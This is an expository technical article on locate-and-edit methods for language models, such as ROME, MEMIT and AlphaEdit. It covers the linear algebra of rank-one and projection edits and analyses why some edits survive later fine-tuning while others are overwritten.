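# Why some weight edits survive later training and others are overwritten

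## What a weight edit is and what it means for one to survive

A weight edit changes a trained neural network by computing new values for a few of its weights, the numbers that training has set, instead of training the network further. In a language model, the purpose is usually narrow, such as replacing one outdated fact or making answers shorter. The weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The editor computes a matrix E and adds it to a trained matrix W, so that the model then runs with W + E. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that interest in such methods arose because the facts in a language model go out of date, and retraining a large model to correct a few of them is expensive.

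Companies and users usually train edited models further for new tasks, and that training changes the edited matrix, the matrices around it, or both. Some edits still work afterwards, while others stop working.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tracked how one edit faded. Given the words "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by", the original model ranked Microsoft first, with a probability of 0.258. They then used ROME, a method that changes a single matrix, to install the false answer Apple, whose probability rose to 0.992. (Researchers often install falsehoods because a model is unlikely to have learned them elsewhere.) Next they trained the edited model on ordinary web text, after removing every passage that contained "window", "mobile" or "develop". After 0.4 of a pass through that text, Apple's probability had fallen to 0.297.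 After 0.8 of a pass it was 0.126, lower than Intel's, and by 1.6 passes Apple was no longer among the top three answers. Although the text contained nothing about Windows Mobile, the model settled on Intel, another technology company, rather than returning to the correct answer, Microsoft.

### The matrix that editors change

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two contributions to every vector. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The second comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, or feed-forward layer, which works on each token separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

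Inside the MLP block, an up-projection matrix expands the vector, a non-linear function damps or zeroes many of the resulting entries, and a down-projection matrix brings the vector back to its old length. In symbols:

m = W σ(W_up h)

Here h is the token's vector as it enters the block, σ is the non-linear function, W is the down-projection matrix and m is what the block adds to the residual stream. Newer models such as Llama-3 and Qwen3 use a gated version with one more expanding matrix, which *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) writes as m = W(f(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h)), where ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The two designs are much alike for editing, because most methods for editing facts change W, which receives one vector per token in both.

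*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of what the block can do with that vector. If the up-projection combines "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one strongly active entry, the down-projection can turn that entry into several facts at once: the bridge is in San Francisco, it opened in 1937, and Joseph Strauss designed it.

### Arrows, ellipses and shadows

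Vectors of two numbers are enough to show the geometry that matters for durability, though real models use vectors with thousands of entries. A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow. The vector (3, 4) goes three steps east and four north, and its length is 5. The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It is zero when the arrows are perpendicular, and for two arrows of length 1 it equals the cosine of the angle between them.

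A matrix turns each arrow into another arrow. The tips of all the arrows of length 1 form a circle, and a two-by-two matrix turns that circle into an ellipse. The half-lengths of the ellipse's two axes are the matrix's singular values, and the larger one is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any input. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. A rank-one matrix flattens the circle into a line segment, so every output lies along a single line.

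Multiplying a nonzero column vector a by a nonzero row vector bᵀ always gives such a matrix. Applied to an input x, the matrix abᵀ computes the dot product of b and x and multiplies a by the result. So b determines which inputs get a response and how strong it is, and a determines the direction of the output. A rank-one edit is an edit of this form.

Projection splits a vector into a part along a chosen direction and a part perpendicular to it. If d is a vector of length 1, ddᵀx is the part of x along d, and x − ddᵀx is the perpendicular part. With d pointing east, for example, (3, 4) splits into (3, 0) and (0, 4). Editors apply projection on either side of a weight matrix. A null-space projection edit confines E to input directions that ordinary text hardly uses. An output projection edit removes or scales one direction in everything the matrix outputs. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026),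 in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, write the removal as W′ = W − ddᵀW and apply it to the matrices that write to the residual stream. To make models' answers briefer, they amplified a direction instead, by changing the minus sign to a plus and multiplying ddᵀW by a strength factor.

### Reading the matrix as a memory

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that MLP blocks work like a lookup table. Each row of the up-projection is a key that detects a pattern in the text, the corresponding column of the down-projection is its value, and the block outputs a weighted sum of the values. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed annotators the texts that activated each key most. The annotators found a recognisable pattern for every key, such as sentences that end in a time range.

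ROME uses a variant of this idea. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat the whole vector that enters W as the key and the whole output as the value. Training has found a W for which WK ≈ V, where the columns of K are many keys and the columns of V are the matching values. From here on, the key k means the vector that enters the edited matrix when the model reads the edited prompt. It is unrelated to the keys and values inside attention.

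Meng and colleagues looked for where a model stores facts by scrambling the subject of a sentence, restoring single internal states to their clean values, and recording which ones brought back the right answer. MLP blocks in the middle layers had a large effect at the last token of the subject's name. To change what the model recalls about the Space Needle, an editor therefore takes the key k at the last token of "Space Needle" and chooses a value v that would lead the model to the new answer. The edit E must change the output by the residual r = v − Wk, so it must satisfy Ek = r.

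An example with made-up numbers shows the effect. Let W leave every arrow unchanged, let the key point east, k = (1, 0), and let the wanted output point north, v = (0, 1). The residual is (−1, 1), and the simplest suitable edit is E = rkᵀ, a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). (Practical methods choose the row vector more carefully.) The edited matrix W + E sends the key north. An input that already points north is perpendicular to the key, so the edit doesn't change its output. An input in between, (0.6, 0.8), has a dot product of 0.6 with the key, so the edit adds 60% of the residual to its output, whether or not the editor intended that.

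The facts that a model learned in training overlap in the same way. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse memories built by adding up one rank-one matrix per fact, each a value times its key. Given one key, such a memory outputs the right value plus cross-talk, which is the sum of all the other values, each weighted by the overlap of its key with the given one. They show that an MLP block, gated or not, is equivalent to such a memory once its internal features are suitably rescaled. They measure how safely a fact is stored by its decoding margin, which is the right value's dot product with the output minus the highest dot product of any wrong value. A positive margin is enough for a clean key, but attention delivers slightly noisy keys, so a working transformer needs a margin comfortably above zero.

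Edits made with ROME and its many-fact successor MEMIT often leave the old fact recoverable, contrary to the memory picture, which suggests that an edit overwrites the old value. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask that sets a small share of the edited matrix's weights to zero, at the same positions whatever the fact. With the mask applied, the original answer again ranked above the new one for most edits, including ones not used to fit the mask. They attribute this to an unusually strong signal from the edited matrix, on which attention in later layers concentrates at the expense of the old fact. Wen and Zhang had concluded that ROME erases the old fact well, since the original answer seldom returned during their training runs. The mask experiment is the better evidence, because an answer can fail to reappear during training and still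 be recoverable.

### What happens to the matrix afterwards

Training works by gradient steps. A loss measures how far the model's output is from what the trainer wants, and the gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. A step moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

W ← W − ηG

where G is the gradient and η, the learning rate, is a small number. The steps after an edit add up to a total change in the edited matrix, the later update U, and the matrix ends up as W + E + U.

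Each step of supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the next token in an example text, given the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole responses, each response gets a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences or from an automatic check, such as one that tests a mathematical answer. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that supervised fine-tuning makes per-token updates towards specific text, while learning from human feedback tunes the response as a whole and also shows the model what to avoid.

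LoRA limits which numbers training can change, and it works with either kind of objective. In the design Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, the trainer freezes the existing matrix and adds a product BA of two thin matrices, whose rank q is far below that of a full matrix. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. After training, the user can merge BA into the frozen matrix. During training, an edited matrix W + E stays fixed, but U = BA (up to a fixed scale) is added to it and can still counteract E. Hu and colleagues trained only attention matrices in their experiments and froze the MLP blocks. After such a run, U is exactly zero for an edited down-projection, so if the edit has stopped working, the cause is a change in other matrices.

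### Three meanings of survival

"Did the edit survive?" can be a question about a matrix, about one layer's output, or about what the model does.

Weight persistence is how much of E remains in the matrix after later training. Glass and colleagues compute the fraction of E that training has reversed as −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖², where ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of the two matrices' matching entries and ‖E‖² is the sum of the squared entries of E. The fraction is 0 when U has no component along E and 1 when U = −E.

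The layer's output at the key needs a separate check, which runs the edited prompt through the trained model and compares the edited matrix's output with the intended v. In the worked example, suppose later training adds a U with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0). The products of its entries with those of E sum to zero, so by the formula training has reversed none of the edit. Yet the output at the key has moved from (0, 1) to (1, 2), an error as long as the residual. The output can also be wrong when U is zero, because training earlier layers may change the key that the prompt produces, which is called key drift. If the key in the example drifts from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the unchanged edit adds only 60% of its residual to the output.

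Behavioural retention is how often the edited behaviour still appears after further training. Wen and Zhang count a fact as retained if the first word the model generates, ignoring stop words such as "the", is the edited answer. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) test each edit before and after training, and call it stable if it works both times, erased if it stops working, and emergent if it works only after training. An overall success rate can hide losses when emergent edits make up for erased ones.

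The answers can come apart in several ways:

- E is intact but the layer's output is wrong, because U adds something else at the key or because the key has drifted.
- The layer's output is right but the behaviour has gone, because later layers now respond to that output differently or another part of the model outweighs it.
- E has gone but the behaviour remains, because the later training taught the same thing: a model edited for brevity and then trained on short answers may stay brief without the edit.

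Cheng and colleagues trained only the layers that the editor had not changed. This left E intact, but edits still stopped working.

### Who needs the answer

People who edit a model to correct facts care mostly about its behaviour. If fine-tuning undoes their corrections, they have to redo them after each round, on every model derived from the edited one.

Model owners also need some edits to survive fine-tuning that they don't control. *FPEdit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes ownership marks into the down-projection matrices of several layers. Each mark pairs a trigger with an unlikely answer, such as "MODEL OWNER" with "MICROSOFT". An owner who suspects that a company has copied the model sends it the triggers and checks for the answers. Often the owner can reach the suspect model only through its public interface and cannot inspect its weights, so the triggers must still produce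 their answers after whatever fine-tuning the copier chose to do.

Others want to remove an edit. Sites that host models let users re-share altered versions without checking what changed, so someone who downloads one may inherit an edit they never asked for. Fine-tuning might remove it, but one test answer that shows no sign of the edit is weak evidence that it did. E may remain in the matrix and affect prompts nobody tried, so this group has reason to examine the weights themselves. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed that one can identify the inserted answer from the changed weights alone, without the prompt, and can often reverse the edit without knowing what it was.

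## Computing the edit: rank-one, batch and projection methods

Infinitely many matrices E satisfy Ek = r, and they affect other inputs differently. In GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, a key has 6,400 entries, so each row of E contains 6,400 numbers constrained by only one equation. An editing method chooses one matrix by adding a second condition, usually that outputs on ordinary text should change as little as possible. That condition determines which input directions the edit acts on and how large it has to be.

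Editors use the key covariance C to measure how much an edit disturbs ordinary text. To compute C, they run the model on a large sample of text, collect the vectors x that enter W, and average the matrices xxᵀ. C has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors. The eigenvalue of each is the average squared size of the inputs along that direction, so the more common a direction is, the larger its eigenvalue. Adding E to W changes the output for x by Ex. The edit's disturbance of ordinary text is the squared length of Ex averaged over the sample, which equals tr(ECEᵀ), where tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries.

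### One fact, inserted exactly

In deriving ROME, Meng and colleagues assume that training has made W the best possible least-squares memory for its old keys and values. They then look for the matrix that still fits the old pairs as well as possible while sending the new key exactly to its new value. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, reach the same formula without the assumption about training, by asking only that outputs on a sample of ordinary keys stay close to what they were. Either way the problem becomes:

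minimise tr(ECEᵀ) subject to Ek = r

The standard tool is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ with one entry per output. It joins the two demands in the expression ½ tr(ECEᵀ) − Λᵀ(Ek − r). Setting the derivative with respect to E to zero gives

EC = Λkᵀ, and therefore E = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C⁻¹, the inverse of C, divides a vector's component along each eigenvector by the matching eigenvalue. Putting this E back into Ek = r gives Λ = r / (kᵀC⁻¹k), so the edit is

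E = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Because of the division by eigenvalues, the row vector (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, which decides which inputs get a response, leans towards the key's rare components.

The denominator, s = kᵀC⁻¹k, measures how unusual the key is. Its average over the sample that defines C equals the number of entries in a key, which is 6,400 in GPT2-XL. The disturbance from a ROME edit is ‖r‖²/s, so changing what the model recalls about a subject disturbs ordinary text less when the subject's key is unusual. Both results are derived here from the formulas, not taken from the literature.

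The formula takes k and v as given. To find k, ROME puts each of about 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name and averages the resulting keys. It then finds v by gradient descent, raising the probability of the new answer while a penalty keeps the model's continuation of a prompt such as "Space Needle is a" close to the original. Only the last step is closed-form, meaning that a formula gives the result directly, without iteration. MEMIT and AlphaEdit also find their target values by gradient descent and then apply a formula.

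### Many facts at once

ROME breaks down when it is used to insert thousands of facts one after another. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Before editing, the model answered 27.0% of unrelated questions correctly. After 10,000 separate ROME edits, it answered 0.9% of unrelated questions and 21.0% of the edited prompts correctly. With their own method, MEMIT, it answered 26.6% of unrelated questions and 96.7% of the edited prompts correctly.

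MEMIT no longer insists that each edit be exact. Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys and the columns of R their residuals. MEMIT minimises

‖EK₁ − R‖² + λ tr(ECEᵀ)

where λ weighs old associations against new ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives E(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ, so

E = RK₁ᵀ (λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

For a single fact, this formula gives ROME's edit multiplied by s/(s + λ) (derived here), so MEMIT's edit has the same direction as ROME's but is smaller. With a typical λ of 15,000, the output at a key of average unusualness in GPT2-XL would move by only 30% of the residual.

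Experiments show little sign of such a shortfall. When Gupta and colleagues restricted both methods to one layer and one fact at a time, the new answer became more probable than the old one on all prompts in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. This may be because subjects' keys are much rarer than average, or because part of the residual is enough to make the new answer more probable. On Llama-2-7B, the new answer was more probable on 96.7% of paraphrased prompts with ROME and 91.7% with MEMIT. MEMIT's lower score is consistent with a smaller edit.

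MEMIT usually spreads its work over several layers, six of them in GPT-J. The first layer takes a sixth of the remaining residual, the next a fifth, and so on, and MEMIT recomputes the keys after each change. Gupta and colleagues point out that this spreading is a separate choice from the formula and would work with ROME too. They also give ROME's exact constraint a batch form, called EMMET:

E = R (K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)⁻¹ K₁ᵀC⁻¹

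It handled batches of up to 10,000 facts about as well as MEMIT did. But it adds 0.1 to the diagonal of the first matrix it inverts to keep the inverse numerically stable, so the edits are no longer quite exact.

### Keeping the edit off common inputs

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) argues that MEMIT's trade-off is the problem, because editors weight new facts heavily to make edits succeed, and existing knowledge suffers. Its method prevents edits from using common directions at all. It estimates the covariance from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, discards every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 0.01, and collects the rest as the columns of a matrix Û. The projector P = ÛÛᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the remaining directions, so an edit of the form ΔP produces zero output for the discarded ones.

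AlphaEdit chooses Δ to minimise three terms:

‖ΔPK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

The first asks the new edits to work. The second, the regulariser, penalises large edits. In the third, the columns of K_p are the keys of earlier edits, so the term penalises any change to outputs that the editor has already set. The solution is

E = RK₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. If the regulariser has weight μ instead of 1, the formula for a single fact with no earlier edits is (derived here)

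E = r (Pk)ᵀ / (‖Pk‖² + μ)

With μ = 0 the edit is exact. Otherwise it corrects only the fraction ‖Pk‖² / (‖Pk‖² + μ) of the residual, so the edit is weak for a key that lies mostly in common directions.

### Changing one direction of the output

An output projection edit has no particular key. It changes how much the matrix writes along one direction d, of length 1, whatever the input:

W + E = W − a ddᵀW, so E = −a ddᵀW

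The edit multiplies the output's component along d by 1 − a and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. Setting a = 1 removes the component along d, a value between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a negative value amplifies it, as Glass and colleagues did to make answers briefer. For example, if d = (0, 1), setting a = 0.5 changes the output from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.4).

This edit also solves a least-squares problem (derived here). Among all matrices that scale the output along d by 1 − a for every input, it disturbs ordinary text least, for any C. This scaling requirement fixes what E does along d, and anything E added in other output directions could only increase the disturbance, so there are no input directions left to choose. The disturbance is a² times the average squared output along d, which is large if the model often writes in that direction. That large change is intended when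 the purpose of the edit is to change a habit.

### Where each method places the edit

All four formulas are closed-form and give a rank-one matrix when they change one fact or one direction. The methods differ in where they place the edit, as a small example with invented numbers shows for the methods that edit facts. Suppose the matrix has two inputs and one output, so E is a row of two numbers. The key is k = (0.6, 0.8), the residual is r = 1, and C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, which means ordinary text uses the first input heavily and the second little.

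The smallest matrix that satisfies Ek = r is rkᵀ/‖k‖², which here is (0.6, 0.8). For ROME, C⁻¹k = (0.006, 0.8) and s = 0.6436, so the edit is about (0.009, 1.243). An ideal projection edit, with no regulariser, changes only the weight on the second input, which gives (0, 1.25).

| Edit | E | Norm of E | Change for the common input (1, 0) | Disturbance of ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.6 | 36.6 |
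| ROME | (0.009, 1.243) | 1.243 | 0.009 | 1.554 |
| Ideal projection | (0, 1.25) | 1.25 | 0 | 1.563 |

(The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.)

ROME and the projection produce nearly the same edit. ROME divides each component of the key by its eigenvalue, while the projection multiplies it by 0 or 1 according to a cut-off, so ROME's C⁻¹ acts as a soft version of the projection. ROME disturbs ordinary text slightly less on average because its formula minimises that average disturbance. The projection has the advantage of leaving the common input completely unaffected.

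Both need an edit matrix with a larger norm than the minimum-norm edit. If θ is the angle between the key k and the edit's row vector, an exact rank-one edit with output direction r has norm ‖r‖ / (‖k‖ cos θ) (derived here). Turning the row vector away from the key, towards rare directions, reduces cos θ and enlarges the edit. It also makes the edit depend on a small part of the key, so key drift that changes that part can affect the edit.

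*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits the methods into one objective with two weights, one on the new facts and one on the old. Making the first weight infinite gives ROME's exact constraint. Making the second infinite confines the edit to unused directions, as AlphaEdit is designed to do.

None of this restricts k and r themselves. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, object that AlphaEdit limits the rows of E but lets k and r, which determine E, carry irrelevant features. From each key they remove the part that lies in the leading directions of 10,000 other subjects' keys. They also build the residual from just two directions, one that raises the new answer and one that lowers the old. They report much better preservation of unedited facts than with AlphaEdit, with no loss of edit success. Cleaning the key also moves the edit off widely shared inputs,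 but it does so before E is computed.

### What AlphaEdit's projector contributes

Fang and colleagues prove that an edit confined to the null space, meaning the directions in which the sampled keys have no component at all, leaves the outputs for those keys unchanged. They support the method with 2,000 edits made in succession to Llama-3-8B, using CounterFact, a set of false facts to install. Three scores recur in such tests:

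- Efficacy is the share of edited prompts on which the new answer is more probable than the old.
- Generalisation is the same share for paraphrased prompts.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about related subjects on which the correct answer still beats the inserted one.

Fang and colleagues report that AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 98.9% and a specificity of 67.9%, compared with 65.7% and 51.6% for MEMIT. The unedited model's specificity was 89.5%, so AlphaEdit damaged neighbouring facts too. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the projector, because AlphaEdit also adds a penalty on the size of the edit that MEMIT lacks.

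Liu, Liu and Li (2026) note in *BetaEdit* that the proof has a practical gap because the covariance usually has no zero eigenvalues, so the true null space contains only the zero vector. Editing methods treat small eigenvalues as zero, and each edit then slightly disturbs existing knowledge. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the disturbance from AlphaEdit kept growing and often exceeded that from MEMIT. BetaEdit therefore adds the penalty on changes to old outputs back to the projected objective.

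If every direction that P keeps has an eigenvalue of C below τ, the leakage is at most τ‖E‖² (derived here). The projector keeps τ small, but this bound is small only if the regulariser also limits the norm of E.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, tried to separate the two. They found that AlphaEdit's default projector is almost the identity matrix. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct it removes only the few dozen directions that exceed the cut-off. This alone doesn't show that the projector has little effect, because a few directions can carry most of what ordinary text sends to the matrix. In the two-input example, one direction carries 99% of the average squared input. Stronger evidence came when they switched the projector off and changed nothing else. All three edit scores stayed nearly the same over most of the range of regulariser weights.

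The regulariser mattered much more. With the projector fixed, raising μ from 0.00001 to 10 changed all three scores greatly. At the lowest value, the size of successive updates grew by many orders of magnitude, and at 0.0001 it spiked sharply. From 0.001 upwards it stayed bounded. Between 0.001 and 1, the average of the three scores varied by less than 1.6 points on each of three models. So an editor needs enough regularisation to keep the updates stable, but tuning μ within that range brings little.

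Yang and colleagues also lowered the cut-off, so that P removed more directions. Specificity rose, but efficacy and generalisation fell sharply. They explain that the removed directions also carry information that the edit needs. The single-fact formula leads to the same conclusion, since removing more of the key shrinks ‖Pk‖², so the edit delivers a smaller fraction of the residual.

Their results still leave the projector a modest role. One of their tests used a plain penalty on the size of the edit, with no projector, and scored 72.2% on specificity in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlphaEdit with μ = 0.001 scored 75.0% on the same model and facts. That gap of nearly three points is well above the variation they found between random seeds, though it comes from comparing two separate experiments. Their own method replaces the projector with a penalty that is heavier on weights to which the model's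 predictions are sensitive, and it reached 75.7%. (CrispEdit keeps a hard cut-off but applies it to curvature.)

An independent replication confirms AlphaEdit's edit scores but not the quality of the edited models' text. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the published code on Llama-3-8B and obtained an efficacy of 99.3% and a specificity of 69.0% after 2,000 edits, close to the original figures. A fault in the text-generation code explained the unedited models' poor output, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text after a fix. The replicators could not tell whether the edits or a remaining bug was the cause. Efficacy only compares the probabilities of two answers, so a damaged model can still score well on it.

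The method also did not work well on every model. Its efficacy was 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B but below 50% on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the causes are Phi-3's merged weight matrices and a step in Gemma-2 that rescales the MLP block's output before it joins the residual stream. Neither suspected cause concerns the null space itself.

When the replicators continued to 5,000 edits, efficacy fell to about 49% on all four models they tested, roughly what guessing between the two answers would give. They read this as a limit on the projector's protection. But at 10,000 edits, efficacy was back up to 97.8% on GPT-J and 69.4% on Llama-3-8B. A model ruined by 5,000 edits would be unlikely to recover after 5,000 more, so part of the drop may come from the test runs themselves, and the replicators leave that possibility open for GPT-J. They also found a decline in general ability,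 with Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, falling from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

### When one edit overwrites another

A second edit to the same matrix is a later update U whose formula is known. Suppose ROME has installed one fact with key k₁ and then installs another with key k₂ and residual r₂. At the first key, the second edit changes the output by

r₂ (k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₁) / (k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₂)

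The first edit is safe only if this quantity is close to zero, and perpendicular keys do not guarantee that. In the two-input example, let the second key be (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the first, and let r₂ = 1. A second edit of minimum norm would not change the output at the first key. ROME's second edit is about (0.022, −1.638), which lowers that output by 1.30. The first edit had raised it by 1, so it ends up 0.30 below its original value. This happens because both edits rely on the same rare input. A real matrix has thousands of rare directions for edits to use, but the more edits it holds, the more they overlap.

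*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested ROME and MEMIT separately by editing GPT-J one fact at a time. With both methods, the model forgot earlier edits as new ones were added, but it forgot almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

A history term like AlphaEdit's limits the damage. In MEMIT's formula, it adds the earlier keys k₁, …, kₜ₋₁ to the matrix that the editor inverts:

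Eₜ = rₜkₜᵀ (kₜkₜᵀ + Σ kₛkₛᵀ + λC)⁻¹, summing over s < t

In the example, with λ = 0.001, the second edit now delivers 94% of its own residual and changes the output at the first key by only −0.04. However, the disturbance rises from 2.7 to about 53, because with only two inputs the second edit has to use the common one. The disturbance would be smaller if more rare directions were available.

Liu, Liu and Li asked why the history term also preserves a model's general abilities, although it includes only edited facts. They prove that the term reduces the total change to the matrix, because each new edit avoids the directions that earlier ones have used. The proof assumes that no two edit matrices point in opposing directions, an assumption that the two edits in the example violate. To check that the earlier keys themselves matter, they replaced those keys with the keys of randomly chosen subjects.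 This also reduced the total change somewhat, but it notably lowered edit success.

Liu and colleagues go further and bound how fast the edited matrix can grow, assuming that keys and residuals stay bounded in length and that keys vary in every direction:

- Without a history term, each edit can add a fixed amount, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of edits t.
- With the history term, the matrix to be inverted grows with every edit. The t-th edit can then add only an amount proportional to 1/t, and the bound grows like log t.
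- If the editor updates the matrix so that it always equals the result of one joint batch over all the edits so far, the bound stays constant.

The paper's tests, which made 10,000 edits one at a time, showed the same ranking. Editors without a history term typically failed within a few hundred edits. MEMIT with the history term lasted for thousands, but at around 6,000 the norm of the weights rose sharply and the model's accuracy on a sentiment test fell. That rise was faster than logarithmic growth. The paper's explanation is that keys and residuals can grow once the weights do, which breaks the assumption behind the bounds. The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT still gave the inserted answer on 91.3% of CounterFact prompts in Qwen3-8B after all 10,000 edits.

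Batch equivalence also requires the keys and residuals to stay fixed, so the editor has to keep the original weights and compute both from them. Equivalence is guaranteed for edits to a single layer, or to several layers with independent objectives, but not when an edit to one layer changes the next layer's keys, as in the usual multi-layer form of MEMIT.

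## Estimating how far later training disturbs an edit

An editor can calculate in advance how much a second edit to the same matrix will damage the first, because the second edit has a formula. Ordinary training has no such formula, but each training step has a simple structure that shows which training examples disturb an edit and how strongly.

### One outer product per token

Consider one token of the training text. The edited matrix receives an input x and produces an output y. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to y, often called the error signal. The weight in row a and column b affects only entry a of the output, in proportion to entry b of the input, so its gradient is entry a of δ times entry b of x. Together these products form the matrix δxᵀ, which has rank one. Adding up the tokens in a batch gives the full gradient:

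G = Σ δᵢxᵢᵀ

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) applied this fact to model editing. Its method, MEND, trains small networks to turn a gradient into an edit, which is feasible because two vectors describe each rank-one term.

A step of plain gradient descent adds −ηG to the matrix, so the output at the key k changes by

−ηGk = −η Σ δᵢ(xᵢ · k)

Each training token moves the output at the key in the direction −δᵢ, by an amount proportional to xᵢ · k, the overlap between the token's input and the key. A token whose input is perpendicular to the key doesn't change that output.

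The same sum describes a whole training run. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, write a trained linear layer as its starting matrix plus one outer product for every input it received in training, an idea they trace to work from 1964. For plain gradient descent the sum is exact, as long as each δᵢ and xᵢ comes from the step at which training used it. The edit E therefore stays in the sum as one term among many, and it fails when later terms outweigh it at the key. (With LoRA, the rows of U are combinations of the rows of A instead of the training inputs.)

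Predicting the sum before training requires approximation, because error signals and inputs change as the model learns. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) presents Ren and Sutherland's first-order formula for the whole network, which replaces xᵢ · k with a matrix that compares how the outputs for two prompts respond to every weight in the model. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland also found that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned. If this holds for edited prompts, overlaps measured before training can show which examples will disturb an edit most, but not how large the total disturbance will be.

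The overlap factor has experimental support, but from facts a model learned in its original training rather than from edits. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a model the countries of 10,000 invented places, then tested it on real facts it had known before. They used four sorts of name, ranging from random identifiers to recombined city names such as "Bergadena". The average cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented names and those of real cities was 0.45, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71, and accuracy on the real facts fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points respectively. Forgetting rose with overlap, as the rule predicts, but much more than proportionally. That is plausible if a fact fails only once the disturbance passes a threshold.

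Kaplan and colleagues also tried penalizing the total movement of the weights. Forgetting stayed near 10 points, and a stronger penalty reduced it only by hindering the learning of new facts. So the overall size of U poorly predicts the damage at a particular key.

Over many steps the terms can add up or cancel. If they all point the same way, the disturbance grows in proportion to the number of training tokens N. Suppose instead that the error signals are independent of each other and of the inputs, with an average of zero and an average squared length of σ². The expected squared length of Uk is then (derived here)

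η²σ²N kᵀCk

where C is the key covariance of the fine-tuning text. In the two-input example, with k = (0.6, 0.8) and eigenvalues of 100 and 1, kᵀCk is 36.64. The common input accounts for 36 of that, although it is the smaller entry of the key. Under these assumptions, later training reaches the edited prompt mainly through the common part of its key.

### Why the editing method doesn't change Uk

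If the key stays the same, the output after training is (W + E + U)k, which differs from the output just after the edit by exactly Uk. E does not appear in that difference. For a given U and k, the disturbance is the same whether ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit computed the edit. (Its length also has a bound that depends on the angle between k and the input directions on which U acts.)

The editing method affects how much of E training appears to reverse. Suppose fine-tuning takes ten steps in the two-input example, each with input (1, 0), error signal 0.5 and learning rate 0.1. Then U = (−0.5, 0), and the output at the key falls by 0.3, which is 30% of what each of the three edits compared earlier added. But the formula that Glass and colleagues use for weight persistence gives a reversal of 30% for the minimum-norm edit, 0.3% for ROME's and zero for the projection edit, even though all three have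 lost the same share of their effect.

The reason is that the two measurements use different overlaps (derived here). A rank-one edit has the form E = rbᵀ, where b is its row vector. Each training token, with input xᵢ, changes the weight measure in proportion to xᵢ · b and the output in proportion to xᵢ · k, where k is the edit's key. ROME and AlphaEdit reduce b's overlap with common inputs, but they cannot reduce k's, because the model computes k.

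To explain why AlphaEdit's edits suffered greater losses than MEMIT's, Cheng and colleagues suggest that the directions AlphaEdit uses play almost no part in the fine-tuning loss, so training can write conflicting information there without penalty. This argument fails under plain gradient descent, because a lack of penalty allows the weights to change in a direction but doesn't cause them to. The rows of U are sums of training inputs, so a direction that those inputs hardly use receives hardly any update. The suggestion could still hold if the fine-tuning text uses directions that were rare in the editor's sample, or if the optimiser is not plain gradient descent.

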